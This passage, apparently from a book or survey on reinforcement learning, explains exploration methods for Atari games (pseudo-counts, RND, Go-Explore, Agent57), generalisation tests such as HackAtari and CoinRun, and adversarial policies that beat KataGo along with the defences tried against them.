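Seeing a new screen changes the model much more than seeing a familiar one again. If ρ is 1%, the pseudo-count is 1 when ρ′ is 1.98% and about 50 when ρ′ is 1.02%. A screen the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if the model has learned from many similar ones.

Bellemare and colleagues checked this in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time. They then gave DQN a bonus of 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. Within 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, this agent learned to get through 15 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, half the number of frames DQN had used.

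*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that an agent can also estimate visit counts without a probability model. At each visit to a state, the agent draws a random +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict the draw from the observation. The best prediction for a state visited n times is the average of its n draws. The expected square of that average is 1/n, so the agent can roughly estimate n from the square of the network's output.

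### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues turned novelty into a prediction task, which they call random network distillation (RND). A target network with random weights that never change converts each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor f̂, trains on the screens the agent visits to produce the same list. The bonus is the predictor's error:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

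The numbers are arbitrary. The predictor was trained on familiar screens and not on new ones, so its error is usually larger on new ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros, mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

The agent also estimates its future score and its future bonuses separately, and the bonuses continue to count after the game ends. Otherwise, the agent would be discouraged from making a risky jump towards an unseen room, because dying would cut off the bonuses for anything it might still discover.

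With RND, the agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge after about 2 billion frames, with sticky actions and no access to the emulator's internal state. The same learning algorithm without RND's exploration bonus averaged 2,497. In a separate experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500 in its best game. Agents that received no game score still found more than half the rooms, and in the best setting most of these runs reached 6,700 points in their best games. Collecting keys earns points and opens the way to new screens, so an agent that seeks new screens also scores points.

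Results on other hard games were mixed. RND beat the human reference in Venture and Gravitar. Without the bonus, the same algorithm scored 0 in Venture but still beat the human reference in Gravitar. RND found no positive reward in Pitfall!, and in Private Eye it averaged 8,666 points against a human reference of 69,571. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two weaknesses of RND: it depends on a suitable choice of random weights, and its bonus disappears as the predictor learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) aims to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it.

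### The noisy television

Many earlier exploration bonuses rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next observation. An agent with such a bonus may stay in front of a television that shows static, because it can't learn to predict static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes this noisy television problem to the agent treating aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't reduce, as if it were epistemic uncertainty, which it can reduce by learning.

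Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. They trained a comparison agent that predicted the features of the next screen but otherwise used the same method. It averaged 400 points and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Because of the sticky actions, it could not predict whether one more step at the boundary would take it across, so it kept earning a bonus for crossing.

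RND avoids this trap because the target network's output depends only on the current screen. But each burst of static is also a new picture, so it can still attract the agent. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with one that learns to reach a given goal, in a small grid world with one noisy room. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room as the other agent. The noise lowered the RND agent's success rate by about 11% and the other agent's by 8%, so the extra time made little difference in this test.

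Another remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error rather than the error itself. If practice reduces the error in a new room from 8 to 5, the bonus is 3, but if the error on static stays at 8, the bonus is 0. Burda and colleagues thought such measures required too much computation to use at scale, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) both propose practical versions. *Curiosity-Critic* uses a 30 by 30 grid in which half the squares show a new random picture at every step. Its comparison includes two forms of RND, one given the picture and the other given the agent's position, because a square can be familiar even when its picture is new.

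An agent can also ignore whatever it doesn't control. The blog post *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a busy city, where an agent that counted every visual change as new could find endless novelty while standing still. The remedy is to measure novelty only in features related to what the agent can control. These features come from a network trained to infer the agent's action from successive screens. Passing cars don't help with that task, so the network doesn't need to represent them. This probably works less well if the agent holds the television's remote control, because its own action then changes the picture. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* also considers this case.

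*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) bases its exploration bonus on features that capture which observations tend to occur near each other in time. Its agent covered every state of a 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region. These recent tests are encouraging, but they use small artificial worlds with unstructured noise.

Events that only look random are harder to handle. Burda and colleagues list missing information and an overly simple model among the causes of prediction error. The delivery robot that has no concept of a lift can't predict when the office door will be blocked, however often it tries. Its error stays high and it makes no learning progress, just as with static. A bonus for learning progress would therefore steer the robot away from the one door worth investigating.

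### Go-Explore: returning before exploring

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that bonuses often fail for two reasons. One is detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising place. For example, it may use up the bonus in the left corridor, turn right, and then have nothing to lead it back to the unexplored end on the left. The other is derailment, in which exploratory actions stop the agent from getting back to a distant place. If a tenth of its actions are random, it has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of taking 100 actions without a random one.

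Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey picture and treats all screens that then look the same as one cell. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those it has explored least.
2. Return there by restoring a saved state of the emulator.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, with a 95% chance each time of repeating the previous one.
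4. Store any new cells, together with the actions that led to them, and replace old routes when it finds better ones.

This produces memorised action sequences that, like the Brute's, fail when the joystick is unreliable. Go-Explore therefore adds a phase that trains a network to match or beat the best sequences while sticky actions are switched on.

Go-Explore's trained networks averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge. They learned from the results of ten exploration runs of 2 billion frames each, then from another 10 billion frames of training. In Pitfall!, where no earlier agent had scored with sticky actions, Go-Explore averaged 6,954 points and narrowly beat the human reference.

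Ecoffet and colleagues also tried cells based on hand-chosen features, which were the room, the player's position, the level and the keys. With these cells, Go-Explore reached the end of the third level, which they count as completely solving Montezuma's Revenge. The trained networks averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human world record of 1.2 million. A limit of 400,000 frames per game restricted the score, and one agent often passed 40 million when the limit was removed.

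Access to the emulator doesn't explain all of this success. *Go-Explore* (2019) points out that classical planning programs score 0 in Montezuma's Revenge because there are too many states to search. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a trained policy to play its way back to old cells. It averaged 97,728 points without restoring the emulator's state, though it used the hand-chosen features.

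A simulated robot arm provided a better-controlled comparison. The arm earned a reward only if it put an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a count bonus found no reward in 2 billion frames. Go-Explore, which used the same cells to judge what was new, found successful sequences within 20 million frames, and 198 of 200 runs went on to produce a reliable policy. This is strong evidence that returning to an earlier state before exploring matters. But nobody can restore a physical arm and a broken cup to an earlier state, so a robot would have to explore in a simulator or learn to return to earlier states on its own.

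### Agent57: choosing how much to explore

Some games reward exploration and others mainly reward practice, so no single novelty bonus suits them all. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) trained 32 policies together, each with its own novelty weight β and discount factor γ. The weights range from 0, which leaves only the game score, to 0.3, and the discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 90% of its value at a discount factor of 0.9999, but less than 0.01% at 0.99.

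The novelty bonus combines two time scales. One part compares the current screen with a memory of screens from the same game, and this memory is cleared before the next game. The agent multiplies this part by a factor between 1 and 5, computed with RND. The factor shrinks as screens become familiar over the whole of training.

Agent57 estimates future score and future novelty with separate networks and adds them as Q = Q(score) + β Q(novelty), where β is the weight on novelty. This was tested in an empty room with one coin, where picking up the coin earns a point and ends the game. A policy with β = 0 should go straight to the coin, while one with a high β should avoid it and keep wandering. A single network struggled to learn the direct route when the other policy's β was high, and separate networks made learning much more robust.

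A controller decides which policy plays the next game. Agent57 runs 256 copies of the game in parallel, and for each copy the controller looks at the last 160 games. Half the time it picks a policy at random. Otherwise it picks the policy j with the highest

m(j) + 1 / √n(j)

where m(j) is the policy's average score in those games and n(j) is the number of them it played. The second term favours policies that the controller has tried only a few times. Because old games drop out of the record, the choice can change as the agent improves. In Gravitar, for example, Agent57 began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that pursue the score. In Skiing it soon settled on a high discount factor, because the game gives its reward only at the end.

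Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. It passed that reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing. It scored 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge, where a version with separate networks but without the controller that chooses among policies averaged 11,540, so the controller was not needed to play that game. The controller clearly helped in Skiing, where Agent57 scored −4,203 and the version without it scored −19,818, below random play.

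The table summarises the history of Montezuma's Revenge. The frames for Go-Explore include all ten exploration runs.

| Agent | Points | Frames | Access and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | 200 million | No special access |
| Pseudo-counts | 6,600 (one run) | 100 million | No special access |
| RND | 8,152 | 2 billion | No special access, sticky actions |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 90 billion | No special access, sticky actions off |
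| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,791 | 30 billion | Restores the emulator while exploring, sticky actions in the final test |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen features | 1,731,645 | 20 billion | As above, plus hand-written detectors for rooms, position, level and keys |

Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57's tests were easier because the game was mostly predictable. Agent57, however, didn't need a restorable emulator or any knowledge of the game. It did need a lot of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that Agent57 scored 3,094 points in Alien after a billion frames, less than half the human reference, and 252,890 after 90 billion. Its successor, MEME, scored 41,049 after 200 million frames.

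### Ensembles and the spread of returns

Exploration bonuses estimate how unfamiliar a screen is, but an agent can also estimate how uncertain it is about the value of an action. One way is to train an ensemble of K networks on the same task, each from different random weights. If network k predicts the value μₖ, the ensemble's prediction is the average μ, and the disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty:

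epistemic uncertainty = (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ)²

Suppose three networks estimate the value of driving north from the office, where the robot has never been, as 4, 7 and 10. The average is 7 and the disagreement is 6. After many visits, all three estimates should be about 10 and the disagreement close to zero. On the slippery kitchen floor, their estimates should also all approach 9.76, even though the outcome of each crossing is still random.

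Bootstrapped DQN, which Ian Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses such an ensemble to explore. It picks one network at random and follows it for a whole game. If it picks the third network, the robot drives to the office because that network predicts 10 there, and the result then corrects the other networks' predictions. Following one network lets the robot carry out a plan over many steps, while random actions at each step tend to cancel out.

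Distributional learning changes what each network predicts. Instead of the average return, it learns the whole distribution Z of possible returns, using the relation

Z(s, a) = R + γ Z(s′, a′)

in which both sides have the same distribution. For driving east on the slippery kitchen floor, Z is 10 with a probability of 80%, 9 with 16%, 8.1 with 3.2%, and so on. An agent can use this to avoid risky actions. But the spread is still there after a million crossings, because it comes from chance. In an office the robot has never entered, the network still outputs some distribution, and a narrow one doesn't mean that the robot has good evidence.

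### Do the estimates rise in unfamiliar environments?

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) tests whether such uncertainty estimates behave as they should. It adds four estimation methods to DQN and trains the agents on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two methods measure disagreement, one among the networks in an ensemble and the other among copies of one network with random units switched off (dropout). Deep kernel learning compares the network's features for a new input with learned reference points. The posterior network estimates how much training data resembled the input, and falls back on a deliberately vague default when little did.

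Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent learns, but it did so only with the posterior network. With the other three methods, it rose or did not stabilize.

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helped the agents learn. Charpentier and colleagues compared agents that chose actions using a random draw from their epistemic uncertainty with agents that used a draw from their aleatoric uncertainty. In all three methods that distinguish the two, the epistemic version learned from fewer steps. The researchers could not include deep kernel learning in this comparison because it gives only one combined estimate. After training, agents that used epistemic draws also earned more reward when the researchers disturbed their observations, actions or physics.

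The test most relevant to an open-ended world replaced the agent's observations with pure noise. Deep kernel learning and the posterior network reliably gave higher uncertainty estimates than in the normal task, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Different networks can make similar wrong predictions about an input none of them has trained on, so their agreement is weak evidence that the input is familiar.

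Even the two better methods have passed only an easy test. The agents received a few numbers, such as the angle of the pole, rather than pixels. Random noise is also about as different from normal input as possible, whereas a lift door looks much like other doors. Disturbed actions were the hardest case, and none of the four methods offers a guarantee there. For example, if the robot's wheels start turning the wrong way, the first camera image still looks normal.

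### New observations and missing concepts

Suppose the delivery robot has an RND bonus and sees an open lift for the first time. The bonus rises and leads the robot to look again, which is useful, but it would also rise for a new poster. The bonus is a single number, so it doesn't show whether the robot needs more data about a familiar kind of object, a new variable for the lift's position, or a new action such as pressing the call button. As the predictor trains on the image, the bonus fades, whether or not the robot has learned that the lift moves between floors.

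Burda and colleagues found a similar limit in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key disappears after opening one door. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys and pass up the immediate points for opening easier doors. The RND agent rarely did this. The bonus was enough to make it explore the consequences of its next few moves, but not to make it follow a plan whose reward comes much later.

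Unfamiliar situations can also be dangerous. Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. In a game, the agent loses a life and starts again, but a robot with the same bonus might keep returning to places where it could be damaged, such as the edge of a lift shaft.

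All the Montezuma's Revenge agents also explored a game whose rules stayed the same. A rule can change without changing the picture, as when Balloch's door no longer needs its key. The bonus then stays near zero, so it gives the agent no reason to try the door without the key.

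## Experiments that change the game after training

An agent that scores well may have learned what its game is about, or only a shortcut that works in the version it practised. To find out which, researchers freeze the network's weights after training and change something in the game. Sticky actions can't distinguish these cases, because the agent also trains with them.

### Other modes and a moved coin

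Many Atari games have several modes and difficulty levels, which look much alike but differ in details such as the number or speed of enemies. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN for 50 million frames in a game's default mode and then tested it for 100 episodes in each of the others. The policies performed poorly in the other modes, even those very similar to the default. In one case, the score in a mode the agent had not trained in rose early in training and then fell, which suggests that later training fitted the policy to details of the default mode.

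We can't tell from a low score what an agent was trying to do, but it is easier to see in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is its only reward. In training, the coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to random places and found that the trained agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The agent still dodged enemies competently, so it had kept its skills but was using them to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The right-hand end of the level plays the same role as the red fire extinguisher beside the robot's lab door.

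The success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent is seeking the coin, because the coin often lies in its path anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 different levels got the moved coin in 59% of test levels, but a simple baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to measure how often an agent would run into it by accident. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than the invisible one, so it may have been weakly attracted to coins.

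The failure is easy to fix once somebody knows about it. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and then spread the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level. Agents trained this way went for the coin wherever it was. This small variation was enough to fix a failure that a hundred thousand levels had not prevented, because the coin had been in the same relative place in all of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies how to find such variation automatically. Its method favours training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In one task, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. A mouse that always runs to the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so the method selects those levels, provided the program that generates levels can move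 the cheese.

Training sometimes doesn't determine which behaviour is correct. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It preferred the gem. That is a mistake if the designers wanted it to seek lines but correct if they wanted it to seek yellow objects, and the agent couldn't have learned which from its training.

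### HackAtari: making the games easier

Most tests of this kind make the game harder or simply different, so a person might well do worse too. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) made the games easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, so a lower score is hard to blame on the difficulty of the new task. For example, an agent that has learned to cross a road with cars should have no trouble crossing it without them.

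HackAtari changes a game by overwriting bytes in the emulator's memory as the game runs. Each game stores particular facts, such as the height of a paddle, in particular bytes, and the original program carries on with the new value. For instance, repeatedly writing the same number into the byte for a paddle's height holds the paddle still. The first version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), offered 50 variations on 16 games. The 2025 version has 224 variations on 33 games, including changes to colours and rules.

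The method can change only what the game stores in that memory. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders while monkeys attack, HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing but can't move the ladders, whose positions are fixed in the cartridge. It is therefore better at removing things than adding them. Having fewer monkeys makes the game only mildly novel, much less so than the robot's first lift.

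Delfosse and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. One kind learns from pixels, like DQN, and includes IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The other kind receives a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image.

### What the agent was watching in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent follows the ball's height, so during ordinary play its paddle is nearly always level with the ball. In the easier version, called "lazy enemy", the opponent stands still after hitting the ball back. Agents that had mastered Pong began to miss the ball in this version, even though the change does not affect the ball or the agent's own paddle, and a person would hardly need to adjust.

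A very simplified agent shows how this can happen. Suppose it chooses the height of its own paddle as a weighted sum of two things it can see:

aim = w₁ × (ball's height) + w₂ × (opponent's height)

As long as the two heights are equal, any weights that add up to 1 give the right answer. The table compares three such agents on a field 100 units high. In training, the ball and the opponent are both at 80. In the test, the ball is at 80 but the opponent has stopped at 20.

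| Weight on ball | Weight on opponent | Aim in training | Aim in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80 | 26 |

All three agents earn the same reward in training, so the learning algorithm does not favor the first. It may even favor the third, since a paddle is bigger than the ball and stays in one column of the screen, which probably makes it easier for a filter to detect. If the agent's paddle is 10 units high, the second and third agents miss by a wide margin in the test.

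More practice against the ordinary opponent would not help, because the two heights would still match. The usual kind of exploration would not help either, because no joystick action makes the opponent stop following the ball. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues described the general form of this problem, in which several different worlds fit everything the agent has seen and differ only in the test.

A real network is more complicated than a sum of two numbers, and the drop in score may have another explanation. The network never saw a moving ball with a motionless opponent in training, so the combination might disrupt its features for reasons that have little to do with following the paddle. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by moving the opponent's paddle while keeping the ball still and checking whether the agent's paddle follows. Under either explanation, the agent's play depends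 on whether the opponent moves, which should not matter for returning the ball.

### Scores for agents and people

IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games that Delfosse and colleagues also tested people on. The agents had trouble even with a road where no cars were driving.

The object-based agents, which receive positions rather than pixels, coped with changes of colour, as expected, but failed after most of the changes to the rules. Better object recognition would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. An agent that receives the exact heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle can still rely on the paddle's height when it should use the ball's.

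For the human study, Delfosse and colleagues recruited 160 people and kept the data of 128, though one passage of the paper gives the number as 134. The participants played the original game and then a version the researchers had judged to be easier. They improved on most games but got worse at Ms. Pac-Man, which suggests that the change to that game did not make it simpler for players.

IMPALA stayed above the human level on average, even in the altered games, so the title's claim that agents are "not even close" to human intelligence doesn't mean that they played worse than people. An agent that scores 500% of the human reference and loses 60% of its score is still at 200%. The experiment compares the direction of the change in performance, which was mostly up for people and mostly down for agents.

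### How far the comparison with people goes

The finding that agents use shortcuts comes from one of the cleanest kinds of comparison in this field. The same frozen network plays two versions of a game that differ in one respect, and it scores lower on the changed version. The finding therefore does not depend on the results from human players.

Extending this conclusion to human intelligence is much less secure, because the participants and the agents differed in experience as well as in their minds. The participants had a lifetime of experience with balls, roads and ladders, and many had presumably played other video games. Each agent had seen only one version of one game. An agent that has met only opponents who follow the ball has no reason to treat this behavior as incidental rather than as a rule of Pong, whereas anyone who has played table tennis knows that opponents sometimes stand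 still.

People also had two advantages during the test. The sample information page in the paper names the change, so participants who received a page like it knew what to expect, while a frozen network cannot use a sentence like "your opponent will now stand still". People also kept learning as they played, so a player who missed the first ball could adjust before the second. A fairer contest might compare people with agents that can keep learning for the same few minutes, or with agents that have practised many games, although a few minutes would probably not be enough for an agent that needed weeks of play to learn the original.

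The agents' failures are a practical problem even if people have an unfair advantage in the comparison. The owner of the delivery robot still needs it to work after the building's first refurbishment. The comparison with people matters for explaining the failure, but it leaves open whether the cause is deep reinforcement learning itself or training on a single version of a single game.

### The same test on rebuilt games

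*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same group, avoids the limits of the console's memory by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch. Researchers can change any rule or image in a few lines of code. For example, they can move the ladders in Kangaroo, replace the images of objects, or penalize the player for punching. The rewritten games also run on the same chip as the network, and 100 million steps of training from pixels take less than an hour.

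They trained agents on 15 of these games with PPO, a widely used method that improves the policy directly in small steps, and then tested them on altered versions without further learning. Scores fell on most combinations of game and change. In several games, the agent failed when the objects were redrawn, even though the game played exactly as before.

This makes it less likely that the 2025 result was an artefact of altering an old console's memory. It isn't independent confirmation, because the same people chose the changes. Each game also had just three runs, and the agents trained for only 10 million steps in the standard setting, so some were still far from mastering the original game.

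JAXtari found another sign of fragility almost by accident. Its rebuilt games are close enough to the originals that agents learn them at a similar rate and find the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. But small differences in the game's code or in the random numbers it draws, which a person might not notice while playing, are enough to keep an agent trained on one version from transferring directly to the other.

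The paper is also more careful than its predecessor about what counts as a fair test. Some changes alter the objective or the best policy, which makes a lower score ambiguous. For example, one possible change turns bonuses into penalties. If the fruit in a game looks the same but now subtracts points, a frozen agent that keeps collecting it is doing what it learned to do. A person who had not yet looked at the score would do the same. The lazy opponent in Pong is a better test because the old way of playing would still work if the agent had learned to watch the ball.

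### Would a world model help?

None of the agents in the 2025 study had a world model, and PPO doesn't learn one either, which leaves a gap in the evidence. An agent like DreamerV3, which learns to predict what it will observe, might have to track the ball itself, because predicting the ball in the wrong place would count as an error. It might then have the right feature available when the opponent stops. But its model would also have been trained only on opponents that follow the ball.

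The closest experiments on world models don't show how agents behave when a game changes after training. *STORI* (2025) trained and tested DreamerV3 and a similar agent, STORM, on the same altered versions of Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and Bank Heist. Its results therefore measure how well the agents learn a changed game.

*WMAttack* (2026) adds a disturbance to what a trained agent observes, computed to do as much harm as possible. Its best attack cut DreamerV3's score by 52% in Assault, 88% in Breakout and 97% in Boxing, so a world model doesn't protect an agent against such attacks. These disturbances almost never arise by chance, so the result is little evidence of how an agent would respond to a stationary paddle.

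*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026) freezes the world model of a trained agent, trains a new policy from scratch inside it, and then tests that policy in the real game. The new policy may reach situations that the original agent had learned to avoid, so it depends on parts of the model that the original never used. The weak models in the title belong to agents that play Pong well, so a good score doesn't guarantee a good model of the game. Researchers would want to check the model separately before trusting it to simulate a changed game.

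### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

AlphaGo lost a single game to Lee Sedol, after his move 78, but researchers have since shown that strong Go programs lose reliably to opponents that search for their mistakes. The rules, board and pieces are the same as in training, and only the opponent's way of playing is new.

Their target was KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public. It works much like AlphaZero, and its search is measured in visits, the number of simulations it runs per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

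Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. In ordinary self-play, a program's search assumes that the opponent will reply as the program itself would. The adversary's search instead uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it can steer towards positions in which KataGo makes mistakes. The adversary must be able to query the network, but it doesn't need access to the weights.

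An early adversary's trick depended on KataGo passing too soon. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a simple patch that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has legal moves outside its own territory. The next weakness was much harder to remove. The adversary places a group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring. The adversary then closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo behaves as if the ring were safe until it is too late, and loses the whole ring at once. With this cyclic attack, the adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

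More search gives KataGo only limited protection, since the adversary could still win when KataGo used ten million visits per move. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe in nearly all the positions the search reaches, searching more positions mostly repeats the error. The network's probabilities probably also lead the search away from the line that would show the danger, as with move 78.

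The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs, but its method is simple enough for a person to copy. A team member who is an expert Go player learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. People can also defend against it fairly easily, and Tseng and colleagues note that the defence is easy to explain to a novice.

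### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo, or a program like it, could be made safe from such opponents. They first examined a defence that KataGo's developers had already adopted. From December 2022, the developers started a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo won 94% of its games against the old adversary without searching, and later networks never lost to it.

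But after the old adversary trained further against the defended KataGo, its win rate rose from 0% to as much as 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence had. It won with a slight variant of the same attack, in which the ring is longer and larger. Another adversary found a quite different attack, the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't make its planned recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's input includes the moves that this rule forbids.

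The second defence was an arms race. The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, about 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. With at least 16 visits, each new version usually beat all the earlier adversaries and lost to the next one. What KataGo learned from one variant of the ring apparently did not carry over to the next, although people hardly see a difference between them.

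The third defence used a different network design. KataGo uses convolutional layers, whose filters look at small patches of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a design that can relate any part of the board directly to any other. The program reached the level of top human players with heavy search and won two of three games against professionals. When it first played the original adversary, it lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. It lost far more often to a version of the adversary trained against it.

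The table gives the win rates of new adversaries against each defended program. The second figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that ran the project.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
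| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary won nearly every game against the undefended KataGo, while the new adversary trained against the nine-round version won only 4%. Attackers needed more computing, and some of their attacks failed once the program searched more. But the final adversary of the arms race used only 26% as much computing as went into its victim, and it won 42% of its games against very deep search.

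*ResTNet* (2024) alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. It plays better than a comparable convolutional network and significantly lowers the success rate of the cyclic attack, which averaged 70% without this design. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable.

### Why a strong average says little about the worst case

KataGo can beat every professional in the world, yet it can lose to an adversary that amateurs can beat. These results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a single scale of playing strength, such as a rating, can't represent them.

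Let w(o) be a program's win rate against an opponent who plays in style o, and p(o) the share of its games in which it meets that style. Then

average = Σ p(o) w(o)

worst case = min w(o)

The worst-case win rate can never be higher than the average, but it can be zero even when the average is almost perfect. If a style turns up in one game in a million and always beats the program, the program's average win rate can still be 99.9999%. Training raises the average, which fixing this weakness would barely change. An adversary ignores the shares p(o) and looks for the style with the lowest w(o).

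Self-play makes the mix of training examples especially uneven. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, its opponent, another copy of KataGo, makes the same error and doesn't try to capture the ring, so the games contain hardly any examples that would correct it. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the weakness, now that the transformer experiment has ruled out convolutional layers as the explanation. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents.

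The same gap between average and worst case appears in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested agents in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, though this result comes from one training run per defence.

Surviving an attack doesn't prove that a program is robust, because a stronger attacker may exist. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defended agents and tested them against 432 versions of one kind of learned attacker, each with different settings. The attackers that did the most damage to one defence were mostly different from those that did the most damage to another. Testing a new defence only with the attackers that beat the last one therefore tends to make it look stronger than it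 is. KataGo, for example, seemed fixed as long as it faced only the original adversary.

The delivery robot is in a milder position than KataGo because it normally has no opponent searching for its mistakes. If it meets difficult situations only by accident, its average over ordinary days is a reasonable guide to how often it will fail. But at 100 deliveries a day, a situation that arises once in 10,000 deliveries will arise about every 100 days, and even one failure is serious if it sends the robot down a lift shaft. The worst case matters more when somebody stands to gain from it. A thief who discovered that the robot stops for anything resembling a door could stop it that way every day, just as the Go expert could repeat the cyclic attack.

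The same exploit keeps working because the victim in all these experiments is frozen. A human professional who lost a large ring to an amateur would probably be suspicious the next time. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update the program while its opponents are still working out how to beat it, so that an exploit that has worked before may stop working.

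## Experiments in which the agent keeps learning while the world changes

A Go program that has stopped learning can keep losing to the same trick. Continued learning gives it a chance to correct the mistake, but the correction takes time, and learning something new can damage what the program already knew. To measure both effects, researchers change the world partway through a run while the agent keeps learning.

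### Detecting, characterising and accommodating a change

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme gave agents the three tasks of detecting, characterising and accommodating novelty (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023, *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*). Suppose a lift starts running in the delivery robot's building. The robot detects the change if it notices that something is different, characterises it if it works out that the office door is blocked whenever the lift is at this floor, and accommodates it if the parcels still arrive. Balloch points out that an agent can accommodate novelty without explicitly detecting or characterising it, by continuing to learn from its rewards.

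The programme separated the people who designed the changes from the people who built the agents. This is a strength, because builders who know what changes are coming can prepare their agents for them.

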